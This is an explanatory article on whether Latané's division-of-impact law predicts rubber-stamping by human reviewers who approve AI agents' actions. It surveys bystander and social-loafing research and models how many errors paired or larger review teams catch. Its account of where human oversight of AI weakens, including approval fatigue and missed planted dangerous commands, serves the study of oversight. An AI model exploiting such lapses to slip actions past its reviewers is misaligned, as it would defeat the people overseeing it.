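# Diffusion of responsibility among human reviewers of AI actions: does Latané's division-of-impact law predict rubber-stamping?

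## Latané's law and the oversight queue

Social impact theory, which the American psychologist Bibb Latané developed in the 1970s, describes how other people change what a person feels and does. Its principle of division of impact holds that when a demand falls on several people at once, each feels less of it than one person alone would, and that the reduction follows a simple formula based on the number of people. Latané's examples were emergencies, restaurant tips and group tasks. The formula may also apply when many people check what AI systems do.

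Human reviewers work through an oversight queue, a stream of AI actions or outputs that they must approve, reject or escalate. Suppose an insurer uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to pay claims, correct customer records and send letters. One of 50 employees must approve each large payment before it goes out. The employee opens the next request, reads the agent's summary and clicks a button. The insurer needs 50 people because AI agents can produce more actions, and produce them faster, than their overseers can follow, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

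Such approval steps are now common. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms independently arrived at structured human oversight. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, can ask a person to confirm an action, or can return control so that the person can change the action's parameters or add context before it runs. The same document reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core weakness. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable.

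If Latané was right, each reviewer added to make a check more reliable may lead the others to check less. So the insurer has reason to ask whether a reviewer in a team of 50 looks less carefully than the same person would alone, and whether Latané's law predicts by how much.

### Two formulas

Latané and Wolf (1981) define social impact in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* as any change in an individual that results from the real, implied or imagined presence of other people. In the theory, the source exerts the influence and the target receives it. In an oversight queue, the source is whoever demands careful review, such as a manager or a regulator, and the target is the reviewer.

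The sources' impact depends on their strength (status, power or ability), immediacy (closeness in space or time) and number. These factors multiply, so a change in one matters more when the others are high. For example, a chief executive's rank adds more force to a demand made in person than to the same demand in last year's policy manual.

The best-known part of the theory concerns number alone. Latané and Harkins (1976), in *Cross-modality matches suggest anticipated stage fright a multiplicative power function*, give two equations. When one person faces many sources, as a performer faces an audience, impact grows:

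I = sN^t

Here I is the impact on the target, N is the number of people acting as sources, and s is a scaling constant equal to the impact one person would have in that situation. The exponent t sets how fast impact grows with N. Latané expected t to be below 1, which means that each additional person adds less impact than the one before, just as a second bulb in a dark room makes more difference than a fifteenth. S. S. Stevens had proposed that perceived brightness or loudness rises as a power of physical intensity, and Latané supposed that people respond to other people in a similar way. For example, if t were 0.5, four listeners would cause twice the tension of one, and it would take sixteen to double it again.

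When many people together face one source, the sign of the exponent changes:

I = sN^-t

In the division of impact, N is now the number of targets and I is the impact on each of them. With t again at 0.5, two people who face a demand together each feel 71% of what one person alone would feel, three feel 58% and four feel 50%. Most of that drop comes with the second and third person. Adding a twenty-first person to a group of twenty changes little.

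In the law, t lies between 0 and 1. If t were 0, the presence of others would make no difference, and if t were 1, the demand would be divided into equal shares that add up to the original. Between those limits, each person feels less pressure than they would alone, but the total pressure on the team, N times sN^-t, still rises with every added member. For example, if two people each feel 71% of the pressure a lone person would, their total is 142%.

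Latané and Harkins do not argue separately for keeping t below 1 in the dividing case. The restriction follows in the growing case from the idea that each extra person adds less than the last. But any positive exponent gives a curve that flattens out in the dividing case, so only measurement can support the restriction there.

### From a staged seizure to a general theory

The idea began with an experiment in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each session placed one New York University student alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time. An early speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he stammered, asked for help, choked and fell silent. All the voices the student heard were recordings, and she could not find out what anyone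 else was doing. The experimenters timed how long she took to leave the room and report the apparent seizure.

The experiment varied how many other people the student believed were listening. The paper describes groups of two, three and six, but these figures include the victim, so the numbers of potential helpers were one, two and five. Of the 13 students who thought that only they could hear, 85% reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes in. This fell to 62% of the 26 who believed there was one other listener and 31% of the 13 who believed there were four others. The samples are small, but the trend is steep, and average response times rose too, from 52 to 93 to 166 seconds.

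Darley and Latané had offered three reasons to expect this. Responsibility for helping is spread over everyone present, as is any blame for failing to help, and a bystander who cannot see the others can assume that one of them has already acted. All three reasons apply easily to a reviewer who knows that a colleague will also look at the request.

Darley and Latané calculated the victim's chance of getting help from at least one bystander as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where n is the number of bystanders and P is the chance that any one of them helps by a given time when they believe n are present. Applied to the percentages above, the formula gives an 85% chance of a report with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each person's lower likelihood of helping almost exactly offset the larger number of people who could help. Early on, the larger group did worse. Forty-five seconds after the seizure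 began, about half of the lone bystanders had helped, but nobody in the five-bystander condition had.

The students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did. Their behaviour showed that it had, so a staff survey is a poor way to find out whether reviewers rely on each other. The participants also could not observe one another, so the belief that others were listening was enough to produce the effect. Hiding reviewers' findings from each other would therefore not remove it by itself.

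The 1968 paper opens with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours supposedly watched without calling the police. The story is doubtful, and Barleben and O'Mahony note in *Bystander Effect*, a textbook chapter, that it is unclear whether any neighbours heard her cries and failed to alert the authorities. The paper's experiment does not depend on the story. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning and colleagues (2007) separate the story from the research tradition it inspired, which they regard as robust.

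Over the following decade Latané generalized the bystander finding to social influence. His 1976 paper with Harkins, which was mainly about stage fright, set out both equations and cited the bystander research as support for division. *The Psychology of Social Impact*, his full statement of the theory in 1981, added that the impact on each target should fall with the strength and immediacy of the other targets, as well as their number. A junior reviewer paired with a senior one should therefore feel less of the demand than one paired with another junior. The seizure experiment included a small test of this prediction. In one version the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in a hospital emergency ward, and so was better able to help. All five participants in that condition reported the seizure, and no more slowly than the rest. The sample is too small to settle the matter,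 but the result does not support the prediction about strength.

### A feeling, a fall in effort and a formula

Writers on oversight often use "diffusion of responsibility", "social loafing" and "division of impact" as if they meant the same thing. Diffusion of responsibility is the feeling of being less responsible for acting because others could act too. Social loafing is a person's tendency to put in less effort when their work is combined with other people's than when they work individually. Division of impact is the formula Latané offered to describe both.

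*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) explains the connection through an old study in which workers pulled on a rope alone or in groups. The request to pull hard is a social pressure. The more people it falls on, the less of it each one feels, and if people work in proportion to the pressure they feel, each will pull less. But a team can also underperform because its members pull at different moments. To separate reduced effort from poor coordination, Latané and colleagues had students shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed that one or five others were shouting too. Volume dropped on those trials, and since coordination could not fail, the drop had to come from reduced effort.

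The evidence that people feel less responsible is more indirect. Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others had reduced their participants' sense of personal responsibility, but they measured whether and how fast people acted. When they asked participants afterwards what had gone through their minds, the answers did not differ between conditions. In a queue, reviewers' effort can easily fail to match how responsible they feel. One reviewer may feel wholly responsible but skim at the end of a long shift, while another may assume that a colleague will catch any problem but read every line because the software logs reading time. An operator who finds careless approvals has evidence of low effort, but still has to show that the presence of other reviewers caused it.

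### What counts as rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving an item without the checking needed to catch an error. A high approval rate does not show rubber-stamping, though people often infer it from one. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 requests, of which 980 are sound. A reviewer who studies every request and judges each one correctly approves 98%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 20 requests at random also approves 98%, but on average catches fewer than one of the 20 faulty ones.

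The share of faulty items a reviewer stops is a better measure of rubber-stamping than the share of all items they approve. Operators rarely know which live items are faulty, but they can add items with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably for safe commands. It also reports that in a separate trial, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command.

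Missing a seeded error does not prove that a reviewer was careless, because diligent reviewers can overlook subtle errors. Careless reviewers can also catch errors by luck. The relevant test of Latané's law compares how many seeded errors the same kind of reviewer catches when solely responsible for an item with how many they catch when others share responsibility.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes a similar distinction. It wanted organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO's later report on recruitment software, *Meaningful human involvement*, gives the example of a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager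 looks closely at the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as rubber-stamped, and in law as decisions the machine made alone, even though the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. Because the manager gave the green candidates a real review, a single figure for the whole queue would have hidden the problem.

### Applying the law to paid reviewers

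Applying the formula to the insurer's queue requires a value for N, and 50 is probably the wrong one. For any one item, N should be the number of sharers, the people who could each catch the error in it. If the software gives every employee a separate slice, a set of items that only that employee checks, each item has one sharer however many people work in the room. Under redundant review, two or more people check the same item, at the same time or in sequence, so N is two or more. Redundant review is blinded when one reviewer cannot see another's findings.

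A harder problem is that Latané did not write the law for people whose job is to inspect. His 1981 review drew on conformity, stage fright, interest in news, bystander intervention, tipping, "inquiring for Christ", group productivity and crowding in rats. The students in the seizure experiment had no assigned duty to help, faced the emergency once, and could hear plainly that something was wrong. A reviewer has accepted the duty, faces it hundreds of times a week, and has to find the error before there is anything to report. Unlike a passive bystander, who stays in the room, a passive reviewer clicks "approve" and leaves a record that looks like work.

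The tasks also differ. Latané and colleagues studied shouting and clapping, where success means producing as much as possible, and they distinguish such tasks from those where the goal is accuracy. Review is the second kind. Students shouting in a group also had good reason to think that nobody could pick out one voice, whereas many employers can trace each approval to a named person and compare it with a standard, which psychologists call evaluation potential.

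These differences could enter the formula in two ways. Pay and a sense of duty might raise s, the impact of the demand on a person alone. Every reviewer would then take more care, but the proportional loss from sharing would remain. With t at 0.5, two reviewers sharing the demand would each still feel 71% of the impact that one alone would feel. Individual evaluation might instead bring t close to zero, and then sharing would barely reduce the impact on each reviewer. The equation is compatible with either outcome, so to find out which one holds in a given queue, its operator has to vary the number of sharers and count the errors that reviewers catch.

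## How well the law has held up in tests

Such a trial takes time, so an operator may prefer to borrow a value of t from published research. Psychologists have measured how people respond to a shared demand in restaurants, lifts, laboratories and e-mail. Most found that people do less when others share the demand, but the size of the decline varied widely. Few of the studies can show that the decline follows Latané's curve rather than another declining curve.

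### Tips, dropped coins and shouting

Freeman, Walker, Borden and Latané (1975), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Restaurant Tipping*, compared tips from 396 dining groups. The tip, as a percentage of the bill, followed the formula 18%/N^0.22, where N is the number of people at the table. By this formula, a lone diner leaves 18%, a party of two 15%, a party of four 13% and a party of six 12%. Latané interpreted the tip as a demand divided among the diners.

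The percentage tipped does fall as parties grow, but the same figures could arise without diffusion of responsibility. Suppose every party left one dollar plus 10% of the bill. A lone diner with a $10 bill would tip 20% and four diners with a $40 bill would tip 12.5%, even though none of them felt less obliged. Diners may also think that serving four people takes less than four times the work of serving one.

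*Sex, Group Size and Helping in Three Cities* (Latané and Dabbs, 1975) reports a larger field experiment. Experimenters dropped coins or pencils in lifts 1,497 times, in front of a total of 4,813 passengers. The more passengers there were, the less likely each one was to help pick them up. Here too the cause is uncertain, because a passenger who helps quickly leaves the others little to do.

In the first of two laboratory experiments that Latané and colleagues reported in 1979, eight groups of six male students clapped and shouted as loudly as they could, alone and in twos, fours and sixes. The sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. These percentages almost exactly match the law's prediction for t = 0.5, but they overstate the loss of effort because part of the drop came from poor coordination.

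The second experiment, with the blindfolds and headphones, separated reduced effort from poor coordination. Students who believed that one other person was shouting with them produced 82% of their solo volume, and those who believed that five others were shouting produced 74%. Poor coordination accounted for about half of the loss in real groups. Latané and colleagues fitted a power curve to the other half and got an exponent, t, of only 0.14. An operator who infers effort from a team's combined results could also mistake overlapping work for reduced effort. Two reviewers who both spot the obvious errors will together catch fewer than twice as many as one, even if neither has slackened.

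The curve accounted for 93% of the variance, but it was fitted to only three group sizes (one, two and six). A curve with two adjustable numbers, s and t, will pass close to almost any three points that fall steeply and then level off. If s is the output of a person alone, as the law defines it, a t of 0.14 predicts that output per person will be 91% of s in a group of two and 78% in a group of six. The measured drop for two people was 18 percentage points, twice the drop the curve predicts.

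Ingham and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a 1974 rope-pulling experiment. According to Latané and colleagues, blindfolded participants pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was pulling, and at 85% when they believed two to six others were. The first figure implies a t of 0.15. Effort barely changed after the third person. But the people who were not pulling watched, so participants pulling alone had the largest audience, which may explain some of their extra effort.

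### Dividing 100 points of responsibility

These experiments measured what people did, but Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco (2002), in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, asked people how responsible they felt, which is closer to the original idea of diffusion. They put 122 students into groups of two, four, six and eight. Each student answered nine multiple-choice questions alone, and then the group spent up to 15 minutes solving a murder mystery from clues its members held on slips of paper. The experimenter told each group, at random, that it had scored in the top 10% or the bottom 20%. Each member then divided 100 points of responsibility for the result among the whole group, including themselves.

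Students gave themselves 51.8% of the responsibility in pairs, 27.6% in groups of four, 17.8% in groups of six and 13.0% in groups of eight. Forsyth and colleagues compared these shares with a curve based on Latané's theory, 51.84N^-0.61, and judged the match close. This apparent support for the law, with t at 0.61, is easy to misread.

First, N in that curve is the number of *other* members. The curve gives 51.8% with one other member, which matches what the students reported, and 26.5%, 19.4% and 15.8% with three, five and seven others. If N were the size of the whole group, the curve would give 34% for a pair. But N in Latané's law counts all the targets, including the person whose reaction is in question. With N counted that way, the same data give a t of about 1.0, which means equal shares. The version that counts only other members also fails for someone working alone, because N is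 then zero and the formula gives infinite responsibility. It therefore cannot forecast the change from one reviewer to two, which is the change an operator most often has to decide on.

The second problem is that the arithmetic of the questionnaire produces most of the fit. When four people each divide 100 points among the four of them, the average share is 25 even if every member feels wholly responsible for the outcome. The only thing that can vary is how far people favour themselves over the rest, and their own shares exceeded an equal split by only 0.5 to 2.6 points. Forsyth and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have prompted people to divide responsibility equally.

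A second question in the same study did not have this constraint. Students rated each member's contribution, including their own, from 1 to 5, and could give everyone a 5. They rated their own contribution 4.4 in pairs, 4.0 in fours, 4.2 in sixes and 3.6 in eights, and only the rating in eights was reliably lower. Between pairs and eights, this rating fell by a fifth, while the points from the first question fell by three quarters. Contribution is not the same as responsibility, but the difference suggests that much of the steep decline came from having only 100 points to give.

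Responsibility did not spread evenly. In groups of eight, students gave the other member they held most responsible about 12 points more than the one they held least responsible. Nobody in a group of eight named themselves its leader. When Latané's formula uses only the number of targets (N), it gives every target the same share, which may be wrong for a review team in which one person has a reputation for catching problems.

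### Requests by e-mail

In *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) used people's behaviour to test the idea that responsibility falls in proportion to group size. They e-mailed 400 graduate students a request from a supposed fellow student who could not find the university library's web address. The message appeared to have gone to the recipient alone, or to 1, 14 or 49 other people as well. This setting resembles an oversight queue more than a lift does, because the recipients sat at a screen and knew of the others only through a list of names.

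Of those who thought they were the only recipient, 38% replied. The figure was 33% with one other recipient, 14% with 14 others and 14% with 49. Blair and colleagues concluded that the results contradicted Latané, since replies had not fallen in proportion to the number of people. They saw a step pattern instead, in which one other recipient makes no difference, many do, and adding more beyond some point has no further effect.

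That conclusion goes further than the data. The results clearly rule out a proportional fall, which would have meant 19% replying with one other recipient and under 3% with 14. But Latané's law predicts a proportional fall only if t is 1. A curve with t at about 0.29 gives reply rates of 38%, 31%, 17% and 12%. With 100 people in each condition, chance could easily explain the gaps between these rates and the observed ones, so the results don't distinguish a step from a smooth curve.

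Blair and colleagues also noticed that many e-mail programs showed only the first 10 to 15 names, so a list of 15 and a list of 50 may have looked alike. If so, N should be the number of people the recipient believes are involved. In a review queue, a reviewer's belief about that number depends on what the software displays and what colleagues have told each other, and it may be wrong.

Blair and colleagues describe an earlier e-mail experiment, by Lewis and colleagues in 2004, in which the response rate did not depend on the size of the list. It used the same four list sizes but asked recipients to complete a survey. Surveys need many respondents, so even people who saw only their own name may have assumed that others had received the request. Another possibility is that each person's survey answers are still needed after others respond, whereas one reply with the library's address makes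 further replies unnecessary. If so, diffusion among reviewers should depend on whether they think a colleague's check replaces their own.

### A zoo, and a problem with multiplication

Sedikides and Jackson (1990), in *Social impact theory*, tested whether strength, immediacy and number multiply, as the theory holds. An experimenter dressed either as a keeper or in casual clothes asked 153 adults and 55 children at a zoo, in an authoritative or a mild manner, not to lean on the railing of an exhibit. The researchers recorded how visitors behaved before the request, just after it, once the experimenter had left and in the next room. Visitors complied more when the source was stronger or more immediate, and the number of people receiving the request mattered as the theory predicts, but the three factors did not multiply.

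One field test with about 200 people is not enough to reject the multiplication rule, because detecting how factors combine takes a larger sample than detecting the effect of each one separately. But the test does cast doubt on the prediction that better pay would leave the proportional loss from sharing unchanged. That loss could be smaller or larger among well-paid reviewers than among volunteers.

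### When the effect weakens or reverses

Research on bystanders in emergencies provides much more evidence about the direction of the effect. In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed 56 comparisons, and in 48 of them people helped more often when alone. Barleben and O'Mahony report that about 75% of people helped when alone and less than 53% in groups. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation overall (g = -0.35).

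This is strong evidence that other people's presence usually reduces helping. It can't be used to estimate t, because a single average effect doesn't show how helping declines as groups grow. The average is also a poor guide to any particular setting. Fischer and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every study estimates one common effect, yet they found that the effect depended on circumstances.

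The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognize dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and the resulting arousal makes them more likely to help. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders were all men, when they were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing or people present only virtually.

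These conditions should have mixed effects in a review team. Its members usually know one another, which should reduce diffusion. But other conditions should increase it, because a faulty payment alarms nobody and may look much like a sound one, and a reviewer may know that a colleague is involved only from a name on a screen.

In some groups the effect reverses, and additional bystanders make people more likely to help. In *The responsive bystander* (2008), Levine and Crowther showed people security footage of a man attacking a woman and varied who else was watching. Women said they would be more likely to intervene when other women were present and less likely when men were. In a further study that measured real helping, a female victim received more help when more women were present, but not when more men were.

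Latané's law cannot describe that result, because an increase with group size would require a negative t, which the law does not permit. Levine and Crowther conclude that the number of bystanders has no general effect of its own, and that whether more people means less help depends on the relationships among them. A close-knit review team that takes pride in finding errors could conceivably behave like the women in these studies, but its members could also trust each other's work too much.

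### Objections to the law

Critics have long complained that the law describes a decline without explaining it. Latané and Wolf largely concede this, writing that the theory does not determine when or where influence will occur, or the process that transmits it, and that it works best when combined with a more specific theory of each setting. A formula can forecast well without a mechanism, but only the mechanism would show whether a new setting is similar enough for the formula to apply.

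Several mechanisms are available, and they lead to different expectations for reviewers:

- Wegner and Schaefer (1978), in *The Concentration of Responsibility*, proposed that people in a larger group of bystanders are less likely to become aware of themselves, and so less likely to help. This could apply to a reviewer who feels anonymous in a big team.
- Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that other bystanders heighten a person's distress, so that avoidance and freezing take over. Approving the three-hundredth payment of the week is unlikely to cause much distress, and on this account the bystander findings have little to do with review.
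- Latané and colleagues suggested, among other explanations, that people respond to incentives. If n people split a reward equally and nobody can tell who did what, each gets back only 1/n of what their own effort adds.

Of the three explanations, only the incentive one is quantitative. An incentive proportional to 1/n corresponds to t = 1, so each person in a group of six would have a sixth of the incentive of someone shouting alone. The students who believed they were shouting in a group of six still produced 74% of their solo volume. Either effort responds weakly to such incentives, or the students had other reasons to shout.

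Critics also complain that researchers choose t after seeing the results. The theory requires only that t be below 1, and different studies have produced quite different values. For impact that grows as more sources act on one person, Latané and Wolf report exponents of 0.38 for students adding their names to a questionnaire that others had already signed, and 0.49 for people forming an impression of someone from other people's descriptions. No one could have used the theory to predict these two values, or the 0.14 for shouting.

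Its defenders can reply that the law still rules some things out. It predicts that the first person will always make the biggest difference, and the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments did not show this. Asch asked students to judge the length of lines after confederates had given wrong answers. One or two confederates had very little influence, but adding a third had a large effect. Latané and Wolf admit that this is a problem for the theory and suggest that the first two confederates were only overcoming the students' reluctance to give an obviously wrong answer.

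That explanation was also proposed after the results were known, but they had better evidence too. When Gerard and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1968 with 154 high school students, the first few confederates had the most influence. A power curve explained 80% of the variation between group sizes, compared with 61% for a straight line. A stricter test would estimate the exponent t from some group sizes and use it to predict the results for the others.

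The psychologist Brian Mullen challenged the theory in a 1985 meta-analysis, which found that the strength and immediacy of sources had an effect when participants reported their own tension, but not when researchers measured behaviour. Jeffrey Jackson replied with *In Defense of Social Impact Theory* (1986), and defenders of the theory objected that Mullen had relied on too few studies. Jackson's later zoo experiment with Sedikides is more useful than this exchange because it measured behaviour and found that both strength and immediacy changed it. The dispute was about the sources of a demand, so it does not affect the findings on the number of targets, which matters most for an oversight queue.

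### Three formulas for the second reviewer

Mullen's *Operationalizing the Effect of the Group on the Individual* (1983) had also proposed a rival formula, based on the ratio of the other people to everyone present. Forsyth and colleagues applied it to responsibility and derived equal shares: 50% each for two people, 25% for four and 12.5% for eight. Equal shares correspond to t = 1 in Latané's law.

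Tanford and Penrod (1984), in *Social Influence Model*, proposed a curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. If responsibility follows this curve, one companion makes little difference, a group of three or four makes a large difference, and further people hardly matter.

The three formulas differ most for small numbers of reviewers, which is what most review queues have. When a second reviewer is added, Mullen's version predicts that each will feel half as responsible. Latané's, with t at 0.2, predicts a 13% drop, and Tanford and Penrod's predicts almost no drop. When the number of reviewers rises from four to eight, Mullen's version predicts another halving, Latané's another 13% drop, and Tanford and Penrod's again almost none.

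Effort came close to halving only in the noise made by real groups, where poor coordination also reduced the noise. The shouting and rope experiments also count against a curve that starts slowly, because in both of them the first companion caused the largest drop in effort. The e-mail results fit either Latané's curve or Tanford and Penrod's. On balance, Latané's curve does better than its rivals, but mainly because researchers can choose t to fit the data.

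### Which values of t are left

The researchers fitted the table's estimates for shouting and tipping, and its first estimate for responsibility points. The other estimates follow from the percentages and times they published.

| Study | What it measured | t |
|---|---|---|
| Latané and colleagues, shouting | Volume per person | 0.14 |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope pulling | Force per person | 0.15 for two people, less for larger groups |
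| Freeman and colleagues, tipping | Tip as a percentage of the bill | 0.22 |
| Blair and colleagues, e-mail | Share of recipients who replied | about 0.29 |
| Darley and Latané, seizure | Share who reported it in time | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Darley and Latané, seizure | Speed of reporting | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Forsyth and colleagues, points | Share of responsibility | 0.61 counting other members, about 1.0 counting everyone |

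The two rows for the seizure experiment come from the same students on the same occasions. Their t is around 0.5 when measured by how many of them reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out, and closer to 0.8 when measured by how quickly they responded. So t depends on the outcome being measured as well as on the people and the situation, and a value for one outcome cannot simply be used for another. An operator who wants to know how many errors reviewers will miss needs a t for errors missed, which may differ from the t for minutes spent reading.

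The responsibility points should carry almost no weight, for the reasons above, and in a queue the speed of response matters less than whether reviewers catch the error. That leaves values from 0.14 to about 0.6. The lower ones come from tasks in which people chose how hard to work, and the higher ones from a single emergency in which they chose whether to act at all. Careful review depends mostly on how hard people choose to work, which favours the lower values. The survey whose response rate did not change with the length of the list extends the range to zero, and the results for Levine and Crowther's groups of women fall outside it.

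When two people share a demand, each feels 91% of what one person alone would feel if t is 0.14, but 66% if t is 0.6. All of these values came from studies of students, diners and people who received unexpected e-mails. None came from people whose job was to review the work of AI systems, so an operator who applies one of these values to a review queue is guessing.

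## Counting who shares a decision and computing what the law predicts

Latané's formula needs values for both N and t. N, the number of people who share a particular item, is easier to establish because it mostly follows from how the software assigns work.

### How many people share each item

If the insurer's software assigns each payment to only one of the 50 employees, N is 1 for every payment. Since 1^-t equals 1 for any t, the law predicts no loss of care, even if the insurer hires another 50 people and divides the payments the same way. Division of impact therefore would not explain careless approvals by these employees.

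In a shared pool, payments wait in a common list and whoever is free takes the next one. Any of the 50 employees can take a waiting payment, so each can leave a tedious one for the others. Once someone opens a payment, the software locks it to them, and only they can catch an error in it. N is therefore 50 for picking up a payment and 1 for checking it.

Some evidence from a hospital suggests that pools slow people down. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, which uses emergency department records from 2007 to 2010, reports that dedicated queues for doctors were associated with a 17% shorter average stay and a 9% shorter average wait, relative to a control group. This is surprising because pools are usually considered more efficient, according to a University of Pennsylvania article about the research. The figures measure speed, so they don't show whether doctors who shared a pool also examined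 patients less carefully.

When two people check the same payment, N is 2 whether they work at the same time or one after the other. Cymek (2024) calls these arrangements parallel and sequential redundancy in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. The first person in a sequence shares the demand if they know that a colleague will check the payment later, even though nobody else has looked at it yet. The second person usually receives only the payments the first approved. If 1,000 payments include 20 faulty ones and the first reviewer stops 12 of those, the second receives 988 payments with 8 faults, so the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.8%.

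Counting N takes more care when approval requires a quorum. Suppose five managers can see a payment and two of them must approve it. Any of the five could pick it up. If a single rejection blocks the payment, an error gets through only when both managers who act on it miss it, so N for the check is 2.

Under some quorum rules, a payment goes out as soon as any two managers approve it, even if others reject it. Adding voters then makes errors more likely to pass. Suppose all five managers vote, each independently catches 70% of errors, and none checks less carefully because others are voting. At least two of them will miss a given error 47% of the time, so the quorum stops only 53% of errors, while a single manager would stop 70%.

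| Arrangement | People who could pick the item up | Sharers when it comes to checking |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slices | 1 | 1 |
| Shared pool, one approval | everyone on shift (here 50) | 1 |
| Parallel review by an assigned pair | both members of the pair | 2 |
| Sequential review by an assigned pair | 1 at each stage | 2 |
| Quorum of two out of five, one rejection blocks | 5 | 2 |

The middle column matters when nobody picks the item up. The harm then depends on the software's default. If an unanswered request expires, a customer waits longer for the money, but if it goes through after a day, any error goes through with it. The right-hand column matters when someone picks the item up but rubber-stamps it.

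A reviewer's effort depends on how many people they believe share the decision, as with the e-mail lists, but the number of errors caught depends on how many actually share it. If the insurer drops the second check on payments below $5,000 without telling the first reviewers, they may continue to put in the effort of one of two reviewers when no one else is checking those payments.

### What a second reviewer adds

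The law concerns the impact of a demand, but an operator wants to know about errors. To connect the two, the calculation assumes that a lone reviewer catches 70% of errors and that detection is proportional to impact, so someone who feels 80% of the pressure catches 80% as many errors. Nobody has shown that reviewers behave this way. Detection would fall more slowly than impact if most errors were easy to spot, and faster if catching an error depended on a tedious step, such as opening the original invoice, that people skip as soon as the pressure eases.

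With N sharers, each catches 0.70N^-t of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share that at least one of them catches is

1 − (1 − 0.70N^-t)^N

which has the same form as the formula Darley and Latané used for a victim's chance of getting help.

If sharing does not reduce effort, t is 0 and two reviewers together catch 91% of errors. Cymek uses the same 70% baseline to illustrate redundancy, with a third person raising the total to 97.3%, but warns that people who check the same thing are rarely independent. At t = 0.22, the value from restaurant tips, each reviewer catches about 60% and the pair catches 84%. At t = 0.61, near the top of the range consistent with the published experiments, each catches about 46% and the pair catches 71%.

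Out of 1,000 faulty payments, a lone reviewer would let 300 through. A pair would let through 90 if t is 0, about 160 if t is 0.22 and about 293 if t is 0.61. If t is 0.61, the insurer would be employing a second reviewer on every payment to stop about seven more of the 1,000 faulty payments.

The law can predict more careless approvals by each reviewer even when fewer errors reach customers, so individual scores can mislead an operator. With t at 0.22, for example, both reviewers would score 60% on seeded items, instead of the 70% they scored alone.

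### The exponent at which the second reviewer adds nothing

If two reviewers miss errors independently, they catch fewer errors together than one person would alone when t is above about 0.63. At that value, the pair catches 70% of errors, the same as a lone reviewer, so both miss an error 30% of the time. Each must then miss the square root of 0.30, or 54.8%, and catch 45.2%, which is 64.6% of what a lone reviewer catches. Solving 2^-t = 0.646 gives a t of about 0.63.

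The break-even value depends on how good the lone reviewer is. If m is the share of errors that a lone reviewer misses, the same steps give

t = log₂(1 + √m)

The break-even t is 0.88 for a weak reviewer who misses 70% of errors, and few published values come near it. For a reviewer who misses 10%, it is 0.40. For one who misses 1%, it is about 0.14, the exponent Latané and colleagues found for shouting. The better reviewers are alone, the fewer errors are left for a second one to catch, while each reviewer's detection rate still falls by the same proportion from a higher starting point. An operator should therefore be most wary of adding a second reviewer where lone reviewers already do very well, though this is also where the assumption that detection scales with impact matters most.

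### Larger teams

The table extends the calculation to teams of five and ten reviewers who all check the same item. It includes two values of t above the break-even point.

| t | Each member of a team of ten catches | Two reviewers jointly | Five jointly | Ten jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 91% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.22 | 42% | 84% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 0.61 | 17% | 71% | 78% | 85% |
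| 0.8 | 11% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| 1 | 7% | 58% | 53% | 52% |

With t at 0.61, each member of a team of ten misses five errors out of six, yet the team catches 85%. This is because the average number of reviewers who catch a given error is N × 0.70N^-t, or 0.70N^(1−t), which grows with the team as long as t is below 1. Joint detection then eventually approaches 100%, but it may take a large team to see any gain. With t at 0.8, joint detection first drops as reviewers are added, and it takes twelve of them to get back to the 70% that one reviewer catches alone. If t is exactly 1, the average number of catches stays at 0.70 however large the team is, and joint detection falls towards 50%.

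This reassurance about large teams depends on the shape of Latané's curve. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make nuclear facilities less secure, partly because guards shirk when they can rely on others. According to Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective and lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points for each guard added, so a force of six is worthless. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, the force was far more effective at its peak and never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there well past 15 guards.

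For two guards, Sagan's version gives a joint effectiveness of 84% and Bunn's first alternative gives 87%. A trial comparing one guard with two could hardly distinguish between them, although their predictions for six guards are completely different. Bunn points out that nobody had published data on the curve's actual shape and proposes measuring it in mock attacks. Similarly, comparing one reviewer with two would help the insurer decide whether to pair people, but would provide little information about committees of eight.

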